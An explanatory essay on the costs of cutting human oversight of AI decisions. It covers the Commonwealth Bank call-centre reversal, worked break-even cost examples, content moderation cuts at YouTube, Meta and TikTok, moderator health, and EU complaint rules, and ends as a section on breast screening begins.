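# The hidden costs of cutting human oversight of AI

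## What a human check costs and what removing it can cost

Human oversight of AI means people checking, correcting or stopping an AI system's decisions, before or after those decisions take effect. The people who do this include a bank clerk who reads a loan refusal before it goes out, a radiologist who rechecks a scan that software has marked as clear, and a technician who can halt a driverless car from a control room. As the software improves, employers will ask more often whether to keep paying them. Their wages are easy to count, but the costs of removing the check vary widely and are mostly paid later, by somebody else. Some firms keep most of what they save, while others end up rehiring staff.

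In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, asked workers whose jobs it had cut to come back. It had told the Finance Sector Union in July that it would cut 90 roles. Of these, 45 were customer-service jobs that the bank planned to replace with a new AI voice bot on its inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank justified the cuts by saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. But union members who worked on the phones said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and directing team leaders to answer calls, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's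 workplace tribunal.

In August the bank reversed the cuts. A spokesperson told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The bank apologised, and the 45 workers could stay, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment. The spokesperson's statement did not mention call volumes, but the union says management admitted it had not considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, reported that the bank had conceded that calls had risen and that it had used overtime and had team leaders answering phones.

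The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week off the staff while the total rises by more than that. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the contact centre fields about 50,000 calls a day, so 2,000 a week is under 1% of the traffic, and a modest rise in demand would outweigh it. Neither side put a number on the rise, and the union complained that the bank would not disclose its call volumes. If the union has reported management's admission correctly, the bot may have worked much as the bank said, while the bank misjudged how much work would be left for people.

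The 45 staff handled everything that never reached the bot, along with exceptions, meaning cases that a system cannot settle alone and passes to a person. They did not check each of the bot's answers. The bank has kept automating since. By its own count, its messaging service resolved 84.6% of self-service conversations within the channel in May 2026, and its software transfers customers to a specialist when their language suggests vulnerability. Henderson (2026), in *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push*, reported a further round of cuts in which automation directly affected six positions. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, also made a partial return to human agents in May 2025. CX Dive reported that it was recruiting them so that customers could always reach a person, while its chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries.

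### What there is to cut

Having a person check every case before the decision takes effect is the most expensive form of oversight, and its cost rises in proportion to the number of cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this a human "in the loop", the usual term in the field. It distinguishes this from a human "on the loop", who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate.

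Checking a sample of outputs costs a fraction of what checking every output does. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends that people periodically review a representative sample of all outputs, regardless of their automated test scores, because the tests do not yet cover every type of failure. A firm can use the sample to estimate how often its system errs, but reviewing only 2% of outputs leaves about 98% of the errors uncorrected.

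A firm can also have people review only exceptions, usually cases where the system's confidence falls below a set threshold. This focuses human time on uncertain cases but leaves the firm exposed to errors the system makes with high confidence. Standby supervision goes further, with a person who watches, or merely waits, and acts only if something goes wrong. A quiet day then costs the firm as much as a busy one, and people are bad at watching for rare events for long.

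Firms have reason to move towards cheaper forms of oversight, which save wages and speed up decisions that would otherwise wait for someone's signature. Most human checks also change nothing. On the face of it, a reviewer who approves 999 cases in a row has made no difference to any of them.

Evidence from outside the accounts department also supports that argument. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if every action by an AI system gets the same depth of review, the burden grows with the number of actions, and with a fixed staff each case gets less scrutiny. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes an environmental case study in which a system hands its uncertain predictions to a reviewer. With the cost of a missed case set at 5 units, automation with review cost slightly more than automation alone, at 0.275 against 0.268. At 10 units,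 review made the process 19.2% cheaper, and at 100 units, 78.4% cheaper. The benefit also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. In the simulation, a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy to 0.913, from 0.927 with no review, and the break-even point was about 93%. Even free review makes results worse if the reviewer is less accurate than the machine on the cases in question.

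### Gross and net saving

The gross saving from removing human checks is the wages and overheads an organisation no longer pays. The net saving is what remains after subtracting every cost the removal creates elsewhere. A department can report the gross saving at the end of the month, but working out the net saving requires information from complaints, legal, recruitment and any other affected teams, and may take a year.

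*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which would take ninety minutes to write by hand. The first checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second likes the draft and sends it on after six minutes. The second analyst finishes 28 minutes sooner, but Lijo treats that lead as temporary because the two wrong figures are still in the brief, and their consequences depend on who finds them.

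The most predictable deduction from the savings is the time people spend on cases the AI system still sends them. Where people review AI-written drafts, this work can fill the day. Tate and Yang say in *'Like drinking from a firehose'* that the writer of a report used to account for about 80% of the effort and the reviewer for 20%, but the reviewer now accounts for more than 80%. They also heard of burnout and high turnover among expert reviewers. Their evidence is an industry panel and conversations with organisations, so the percentages are impressions, but the shift towards review is plausible, and the remaining work falls to the more expensive employee.

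Delays can also offset some of the savings from cutting human review. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows mathematically that the average time people spend on a task can fall while the average wait gets longer, because a few errors get past review and later need long repairs that hold up every task behind them. In the paper's model, reviewers under pressure also let more drafts through unread, which is rational because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. Waits lengthen further when many exceptions arrive together.

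Removing checks also lets through errors they would have caught, which somebody has to correct or live with. The organisation also faces a liability cost, which is what it pays for legal risk through premiums, uninsured losses, settlements and fines. This cost can be nil for years and then exceed everything saved, so it is hard to record in a monthly account.

Finally, reversing job cuts can cost money, and an employer cannot oblige former staff to come back with what they know. Commonwealth Bank owed its staff an apology and offered payments to those who preferred to leave. One employee, Kathryn Sullivan, had worked there for 25 years and had helped test the chatbot's responses before losing her job. ITPro reports that she chose not to return.

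Klarna's figures suggest that a firm can pay for a reversal and still come out well ahead. CX Dive reported that the company's service cost per transaction fell from $0.32 to $0.19 in the two years to early 2025. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the AI agent was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. The cost per transaction is more informative because it should already include the remaining agents' wages, though it would not reflect any customers lost to poor service. Klarna has given conflicting accounts of quality. Its results for the first quarter of 2025 described customer satisfaction as steady, but in the month they were published, Fortune (2025) quoted Siemiatkowski conceding that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality".

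### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm makes 100,000 decisions a month with an AI system and pays people $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute, to check every one. Four-fifths of the cases are easy and take 0.625 minutes each to check. The rest are hard and take 2.5 minutes each. The firm then lets the system decide the easy cases without a human check.

| | Cases a month | Minutes per check | Cost before | Cost after |
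|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80,000 | 0.625 | $25,000 | $0 |
| Hard | 20,000 | 2.5 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 1 (average) | $50,000 | $25,000 |

People handle 80% fewer cases, but the bill falls only by half, to $25,000, because the hard fifth of the cases that remain always took half of the time. A manager who budgets by case count would expect the bill to fall by 80%, to $10,000.

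The gross saving is therefore $25,000 a month. Suppose the checkers used to catch one error in every 1,000 easy cases, so 80 errors a month now get through. If each costs $100 to fix, the firm spends $8,000 on fixes and its net saving is $17,000. At $312.50 each, the errors cancel the saving, and above that the firm would have been better off keeping the checkers.

The same threshold follows from the price of a single check. An easy check costs 31.25 cents and one in a thousand catches an error, so the firm had been paying $312.50 for each error caught. This counts only the errors checkers caught, because those they missed get through with or without the check. Lijo calls the threshold the break-even defect cost and prefers to state it in working time, as the minutes saved divided by the extra errors let through. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more errors per hundred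 tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. In the example above, the threshold is 625 minutes.

The break-even cost of a missed error depends heavily on how often checkers catch one. Had they caught one error in 10,000 easy cases, a missed error would have to cost more than $3,125 before removing the check lost money. At one in 100, the figure would be $31.25. A firm that has never recorded what its checkers catch cannot tell which threshold applies, but it can find out by checking a sample. By a standard statistical rule that Lijo applies to AI drafts, about 3,000 checked cases without an error show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. At the example's prices, those checks would cost under $1,000, though the result holds only if the checkers notice the errors in front of them.

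The firm could also check only some of the easy cases. Checking a random tenth would cost $2,500 and catch about eight errors, again at $312.50 each. This would let the firm estimate the error rate, but it wouldn't reduce the cost of catching each error. To do that, the firm would need some way to tell which easy cases are risky. If half of the errors were in the riskiest tenth, checking that tenth would catch 40 errors for the same $2,500, or $62.50 each, and the firm would keep $22,500 of its gross saving.

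These figures hold only if a hard case takes as long after the change as before. If it takes 50% longer, or 3.75 minutes, the monthly bill is $37,500, the gross saving falls to $12,500 and the break-even price of an error drops to $156.25. If it takes twice as long, the change saves nothing, even with no errors.

### Why the remaining cases are harder

As in the example, firms commonly set these systems up to handle high-confidence cases and pass uncertain ones to people. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes this arrangement as a way to raise accuracy and spare human effort. The people who remain therefore see cases that are, on average, more difficult.

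Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, states the effect exactly. Let q be the share of cases that still go to people, and φ (phi) the share of the original working hours that those cases took up. Then

φ = q + Cov(T, e(T)) / h

where T is the time a case takes, e(T) is the chance that a case of that length goes to a person, and h is the average time per case. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If longer cases are likelier to reach a person, φ is larger than q, and the firm keeps a bigger share of the work than of the cases. In the worked example q is 0.2 and φ is 0.5.

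The covariance may not be positive. For example, the software may be unable to read a smudged form that a clerk can handle in two seconds. Canale advises running the proposed routing rule over past cases with recorded handling times and adding up the hours spent on those it would have sent to people. This gives φ before anyone loses a job. It does not show whether those cases will take longer afterwards or how much upkeep the system will need, and both matter a great deal. Canale works through a hypothetical organisation with 140 full-time reviewers in which about 23% of cases remain with people. Depending on the assumptions about effort per case, rework and support, the staff required afterwards ranges from 44 to 169, so the organisation could automate about three-quarters of its cases and need more people than it started with.

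*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) reaches a similar result by modelling the restructuring of three government teams. Most of the time freed by automation went to checking automated output, handling cases the system could not resolve and identifying vulnerable people. The remaining work was also less suited to automation than the original mix. In one team, the average score for automation potential fell from 0.48 to 0.36. These reorganisations are a model's proposals, and real managers might well fill the time differently.

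In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. She observed that a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and tries to eliminate them still leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator gets little support for doing them.

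Bainbridge also wrote that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder than they were before. One reason is that people keep their skills through use. An experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may be an inexperienced one by the time it fails, which is also when the process is behaving oddly and requires more skill than usual. Another reason is that operators lose context. In manually run plants, they came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone summoned by an alarm hasn't had that time, and must act on minimal information or spend time catching up. She also cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and now had to check the computer as well.

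Not all of this carries over to office work. A plant operator may have seconds to steady a running process, whereas a disputed insurance claim can wait until somebody has read the file. The time spent catching up costs money but doesn't cause an accident. The argument about skill carries over better. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies it to a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may gradually lose the feel for what a contract has left out. How fast such skills fade in office work is an open question. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, a firm's accounts for its first years without routine checks will make the change look better than it is, because the people handling exceptions learned the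 job on the easy cases that the system now handles.

Bainbridge's remedies all cost money. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that was impossible, giving them practice on a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, might require the most spending on training. The firm in the worked example could get some of this practice cheaply, since the $2,500 it might spend checking a random tenth of the easy cases would also keep its staff in practice on routine work. The checks would help less with unusual cases, for which Bainbridge recommended training in general strategies, because unforeseen faults can't be simulated.

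## Content moderation with fewer human reviewers

Content moderation means deciding which posts, pictures and videos break a platform's rules and what to do about them. On the largest platforms, software checks content first. A classifier, a program trained to sort items into categories, might flag a video as likely to show graphic violence, then either remove it or pass it to a human reviewer. In spring 2020, the pandemic abruptly sent many reviewers home. Since 2024, TikTok and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, have chosen to cut reviewers and replace them with much better software than platforms had in 2020.

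### Spring 2020

YouTube had about 10,000 people reviewing videos when it began closing moderation offices in March 2020. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options the company had. It could turn down its automated systems and remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let the systems remove videos unchecked, knowing that some of those videos broke no rules. YouTube chose the second option, accepting lower accuracy particularly for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

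Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) gives YouTube's totals for that quarter and the one before. Google's *Transparency Report* gives the corresponding totals for a later quarter, when reviewers were back at work.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reinstated per 1,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
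| January to March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% | 7 |
| April to June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 14 |
| A later quarter, published by March 2025 | 9.5 million | 482,000 | 72,000 | 15% | 8 |

Reinstatements roughly quadrupled while removals almost doubled, so the rate of proven mistakes doubled to 14 in every 1,000 removals. The real rate was probably much higher, because creators appealed against fewer than 3% of removals. They had less reason than usual to appeal, since YouTube had stopped issuing strikes (penalties against a channel) for most videos that it removed without human review. A Financial Times article based on an interview with Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, reported that a "significant proportion" of the extra videos removed broke no rules, but it gave no number (reposted in Low, 2020, *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With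 Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation*).

YouTube also disclosed that its reviewers normally look at millions of videos flagged by software each quarter and decide that they can stay up. Those decisions never appear in a count of removals. Even two million of them would be a large correction compared with the 6.1 million removals in the first quarter of 2020, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most human checks change nothing.

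Broader automated removal did have the benefit of speed. Mohan said that more than half of the removed videos came down before any user had watched them, and more than 80% had fewer than ten views. Human reviewers could hardly have worked that fast, and most of the value of removing a video that really does incite violence comes from removing it quickly. By September, however, Tubefilter (2020) reported that YouTube would bring back more reviewers. Mohan said this was because the software was good at finding videos that might be harmful but often not as good at deciding which of them to remove, especially in cases of hate speech, harassment or medical misinformation.

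Facebook sent its reviewers home in the same month, and the shortage there mainly resulted in content that nobody removed. Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, explained that it relied heavily on people to review material about suicide, self-injury and child exploitation. Rosen (2020) acknowledged in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that, with fewer reviewers, the company acted on less self-harm content on both Facebook and Instagram and on less child-exploitation content on Instagram.

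Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reported that Instagram acted on 1.3 million items of self-harm content in the first quarter and 275,000 in the second, a fall of 79%. Its actions on child nudity and sexual exploitation fell by about half, from around 1 million items to 479,000. On Facebook itself, actions on self-harm content fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, while actions on child exploitation rose from 8.6 million to 9.5 million.

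The missing reviewers don't explain all of this. Facebook's self-harm figure had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, before most of the lockdowns. The Instagram figures are better evidence, because they recovered. In July to September, Instagram acted on 1.3 million self-harm items and 1.0 million child-exploitation items, about the same as before the pandemic (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*). The company was still short of reviewers, but it was assigning those it had to the most sensitive material and had improved its detection software. The recovery may therefore owe as much to better use of the available reviewers as to the return of others.

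The number of moderation actions also depends on how much harmful material users post. The natural check is prevalence, an estimate of how often users see content that breaks the rules. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) says only that self-harm content made up less than 0.05% of views, and prevalence could change a lot while staying below that limit. Facebook could not estimate prevalence for violent content and adult nudity that quarter, and it blamed the temporary shortage of reviewers. The shortage therefore made mistakes harder to measure at a time when Facebook had reason to expect more of them.

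Facebook also handled far fewer appeals that quarter. Rosen wrote that the company could not always offer them, but that users could still register disagreement and it looked at many of those cases. Gizmodo found appeals near zero in every category and quoted an earlier company statement that it "likely won't review content a second time". The drop in appeals could easily be mistaken for accurate moderation. Yet Facebook restored, without any appeal, 533,000 posts it had removed under its terrorism rules, equal to about 6% of the terrorism content it acted on that quarter.

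Tubefilter, drawing on a report by the news site Protocol, concluded that YouTube had erred towards removing too much and Facebook towards removing too little. Facebook's shortfall came in the categories where it still depended on people, but its actions against hate speech more than doubled, from 9.6 million items to 22.5 million, as its software learned to cover more languages.

These numbers are out of date. In 2020, Claire Wardle, co-founder of First Draft, a non-profit group that worked on misinformation, told the Financial Times that AI was nowhere near making sense of "a three-hour rambling conspiracy video". Today's language models can follow a transcript of that length, so the error rates of 2020 are a poor guide to theirs. But platforms still face YouTube's dilemma. If they remove human checks without improving their software, they must accept more wrongful removals, more missed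 harm, or both.

### The cuts since 2024

TikTok began its larger cuts in October 2024. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) reported that the company had told at least 125 of its roughly 500 UK safety staff that they might lose their jobs. At about the same time, some 500 employees in Malaysia, most of them moderators, learned that they were redundant. In its email to UK staff, TikTok promised "greater accuracy, consistency, and scalability" from advanced technology. A spokesperson said that automated systems now removed 80% of the content that broke TikTok's rules, and that the company expected to spend $2 billion on trust and safety that year.

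The 80% is a share of removals, so it doesn't measure how many videos the software missed or took down wrongly. It is also a poor guide to how much work is left for people. They may spend most of their hours on the other 20%, for the reason given in the earlier worked example, and they also review videos that they decide to leave up, which aren't counted as removals.

Besides using software, TikTok would "enhance" its collaboration with outside contractors, according to the same email. One of these, Teleperformance, had paid some moderators in Colombia as little as £235 a month in 2022, the Bureau found, compared with about £2,000 for a moderator in the UK. Moving a job from the UK rate to the Colombian one would cut the wage by 88% without any AI. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union, which represents about 200 TikTok workers, said that behind the AI was the exploitation of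 moderators in poorer countries. He also called it shortsighted to treat safety staff as disposable.

In August 2025, TikTok put hundreds more jobs at risk in the UK and Asia. Unions and safety advocates warned that the replacement systems were immature and could put users in danger. The OECD's *TikTok Lays Off Moderators, Increases Reliance on AI for Content Moderation* (2025), an entry in a database that uses AI to summarise and classify news reports, lists the episode as a hazard, meaning that harm was plausible but nobody had yet reported any. Harm could hardly have been reported in the week of the announcement, since most of the affected workers were still in their jobs.

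In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* names Accenture as one of the firms that have supplied moderators, though Meta did not say whose contracts it would cut. The software would take over repetitive reviews of graphic material, as well as areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still make the riskiest decisions, including those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

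The Financial Times reported that by June large language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, according to Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The article also said Meta planned to have the models handle nine out of ten requests for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which covers the same article, says the models had replaced half of the requests in 2025 and puts the expected saving at billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that its motive is money and cites quality instead.

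Those billions are a gross saving, because some of the money will go back into pay. Meta intends to build up its own specialised staff, who are likely to cost more per hour than a contractor's workers. A similar shift is taking place among people who label AI training data. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) describes companies replacing basic classification workers with specialists, and cites the Economist's observation that job advertisements for annotators with doctorates are now fairly common. Meta ended a major contract in February 2026, leaving more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without work.

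### Whether Meta's software makes fewer mistakes

Meta has published results to support its plan. In early tests, its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and they cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. They also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older tools covered about 80 languages. Meta told the Financial Times that in more recent tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations on average.

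If those averages hold in daily use, Meta would pay fewer reviewers and also have fewer errors to correct, so one of the largest deductions from the gross saving would become a further saving. This is plausible because a person deciding hundreds of cases a day gets tired, and no single reviewer knows the slang of every region. One of the systems in Meta's tests, by contrast, spotted a stolen account by combining a new location, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which looked harmless alone.

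The averages are hard to interpret without the error rates behind them. A 13% improvement would reduce ten wrong decisions in every hundred to 8.7, or two to 1.74. The gain of over 60% for sexual solicitation and the average of 13% come from different tests, but together they suggest that the software does much better on some kinds of content than on others, and perhaps worse than people on a few. As a safeguard, Meta undertakes in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to deploy a system only when it has consistently beaten existing methods, and to compare the system's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers.

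There is less data from outside the tests. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mostly cover the second half of 2025, before the wider rollout, so they are more useful as a baseline than as evidence of its effects. They list wrongful removals as less than 0.1% of the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That content includes hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items, nearly all of which no one would have considered removing. For 200 billion items, the 0.1% ceiling would be 200 million wrongful removals, though the true number may be far lower. To know how often Meta's removals are mistaken, users would need wrongful removals as a share of all removals.

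Meta also disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, or harmless items treated as violations, in the last quarter of 2025. Whatever its cause, the bug illustrates how a faulty system can repeat the same mistake across every post it handles until somebody notices, whereas a reviewer who misreads a rule makes mistakes in only one queue.

Meta is changing how it measures harmful content as well as how it moderates it. Its estimate of how often Instagram users saw adult nudity or sexual activity rose in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better training and workflows for the reviewers who label the samples. It has since begun to use AI tools to help measure prevalence, and plans to reflect this in its next reports. That should make larger samples affordable. But if the measurement software misses the same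 posts as the enforcement software, the published figure will be too low. A modest sample labelled by people would guard against this.

Some Meta employees told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, that the rollout was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta denies. In November 2026 the Guardian spoke to several more. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report that moderation now ran on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the employees also said that the systems had trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. They said users found it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. In reply, Meta repeated its test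 results and pointed out that people can appeal.

A handful of anonymous insiders cannot establish an error rate, and staff who deal with complaints see little except failures. Outsiders cannot check Meta's tests from two percentages either. But the two sides are partly talking about different things. Software could make 13% fewer mistakes while each mistake lasts longer, because the team that used to fix the difficult ones no longer exists. One employee told the Guardian that they had tried to reach certain teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them. A shop that sells through Instagram loses far more money when its account is wrongly closed for three weeks than for a day, and neither of Meta's percentages measures that difference.

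Not every platform has gone so far. YouTube tells users that in most cases its automated systems only flag content for a trained reviewer, who evaluates it before the company acts.

### The moderators who remain

Meta's best argument may be about moderators' welfare rather than accuracy. Moderators look at murders, suicides and the abuse of children for a living, and software that takes over the repetitive part would spare them some of it. Heer quotes the technology writer Charles Arthur on the awkward position of the critics, who object both when people suffer from doing this work and when a machine does it and the jobs disappear.

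Content moderation now depends heavily on speed. Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral student at the University of Queensland and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, led a study of moderators in India who handled posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), they routinely received about 1,500 items for an eight-hour shift, which leaves about 19 seconds per item if they take no breaks.

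Chatterjee watched through shared screens as moderators picked out the items they could judge quickly and left the complex ones unresolved. The design of the tools also affected decisions. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators under pressure were more likely to remove it. They also relied on automated tools that removed flagged words or phrases, because this was faster than judging the posts themselves. In her account, harmful posts stayed up and innocent ones were removed as a result.

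Such a target works, imperfectly, only because most items are easy. If software handles the easy ones and the manager keeps the target at 1,500, reviewers will guess, but lowering the target costs money.

Chatterjee's findings also matter for Meta's comparison between software and people. If reviewers on Meta's apps work at a similar pace, beating them by 13% is a low standard, and some of the gap might close if they had more time. Meta's models also learned partly from earlier human decisions in appeals. Reviewers may have taken more care with appeals than with first reviews, but the models could still have learned any habits they formed by rushing.

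The evidence on moderators' health is worrying, though less clear-cut than the headline rates suggest. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 166 moderators who worked for international contractors, recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and a US sample of 45 people. In the US sample, 19 were moderators and 26 did technical support or data labelling that was not supposed to involve distressing material. Everyone completed questionnaires, and trained interviewers also assessed the US group, at the start and again three months later.

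| Above the clinical threshold on a questionnaire | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Depression | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Physical symptoms such as headaches | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Harmful drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

A score above the threshold is a warning sign, and rates were lower in the interviews. Only one of the 19 US moderators met the criteria for current post-traumatic stress disorder, and three had a current mood disorder. No one in the comparison group had either. Interviewers rated the moderators' trauma symptoms as more severe on average, but the two US groups' questionnaire scores did not differ reliably for post-traumatic stress or depression. With so few people, two or three more or fewer cases would change these results.

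Gauthier and colleagues found that the number of hours a day moderators spent on distressing content did not reliably predict worse symptoms of post-traumatic stress or depression. A poorer workplace culture, measured by questions such as whether the company took wellness seriously, was associated with more depression in both samples, but not with more post-traumatic stress. Negative habits of thought had the strongest link to both conditions.

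This does not prove that exposure is harmless. Most of the moderators spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material, perhaps because employers limited it, and a study cannot easily detect the effect of something that hardly varies. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a stronger link could emerge at longer hours. They also cite earlier surveys in which distress rose with exposure. They had no measurements from before the moderators took the job, so they could not rule out that some were already unwell. Workplace culture did not predict who would be worse three months later.

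Research in Africa also points to working conditions. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators, most of whom had worked on Meta's or TikTok's platforms, and interviewed 15 of them. The interviewees described poor pay, expired work permits, hostile workplaces and wellness programmes that did not help. Of those surveyed, 55% had severe or moderate-to-severe psychological distress. The rate was 78% among those who had worked for Meta and 47% among those who had worked for TikTok, but all of the Meta group had left the job, and former moderators were more distressed than current ones. Some may have left because they were unwell. If the harm does continue after the job ends, most of it falls on people whom the moderation companies no longer employ.

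Gauthier, Chatterjee and Abdelkadir did not study any team both before and after software took over part of its queue, so their results cannot show that AI filtering itself makes the remaining work worse, though it plausibly could. Moderators in the international sample spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material. If software clears away the harmless items and the employer fills the day with what is left, that could rise to six hours, well outside the range that Gauthier and colleagues could test. If the software takes the graphic items first, as Meta intends, the time spent on distressing material should fall.

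Employers have some control over which of these happens. Gauthier and colleagues recommend limiting and monitoring the time people spend on distressing content, moving moderators to other work for longer periods, and training them to deal with stress and negative thoughts. A firm that follows this advice needs more moderators for the same number of difficult cases, so it would spend some of the gross saving from automation on looking after the remaining moderators.

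### The European rule on complaints

European Union law limits how far a platform can cut human review. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024, with exemptions for small firms. Article 20 requires a platform to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a moderation decision. This right covers people whose posts the platform removed or restricted, and people who reported a post that the platform left up. The platform must have qualified staff supervise its decisions on these complaints, and it may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

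In spring 2020, Facebook let many users register disagreement with a decision but did not guarantee them a second review. That arrangement would breach this rule today. Meta's list of decisions that people will still make also covers less than the law does. It mentions appeals against disabled accounts, but Article 20 also covers appeals over a single deleted comment.

The first decision can still be fully automatic, so the cost of the rule rises with the number of complaints, not the number of posts. The wage bill therefore depends on the quality of the software. When YouTube loosened its checks in 2020, appeals almost doubled, and the company had to find extra staff to handle them when it had the fewest to spare. Better software reduces the number of people the law requires.

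That number may already be small. In the later quarter shown in the first table, users around the world appealed against 482,453 of YouTube's removals. Under YouTube's policy, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision looks at each appeal. If each review takes five minutes, the total is about 40,000 hours, or roughly 80 full-time reviewers for the quarter, compared with about 10,000 people who reviewed videos for YouTube in 2020. At 20 minutes each, it would be about 320 reviewers. The real requirement is higher, because complaints arrive unevenly and reviewers can only handle those in languages they know. Even so, complaints alone would require only a fraction of the old workforce.

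The law is less clear about how much human attention each complaint must get. Article 20 requires supervision by qualified staff but sets no minimum time, so a platform could have software sort the complaints and draft the answers. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether an employee who approves several hundred of these drafts an hour is really supervising them. Platforms also have a financial reason to take complaints seriously, because a dissatisfied user can go to a certified outside dispute body, whose fees the platform pays if the user wins.

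The rule can correct only errors that someone complains about. Creators contested fewer than 3% of YouTube's removals in the quarter when half of all appeals succeeded. If a post encouraging self-harm stays up and nobody who sees it reports it, the rule cannot correct the mistake.

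## Breast screening with one radiologist instead of two

Breast screening programmes usually find out what they missed, whereas a platform that stops checking posts may never do so. Many missed breast cancers cause symptoms within a few years, and hospitals record the diagnosis. Researchers can therefore measure what happens when software takes over part of the human checking, and their studies now cover several hundred thousand women.

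Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, typically every two or three years. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists independently examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a further human review decides. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both radiologists want to recall the woman.

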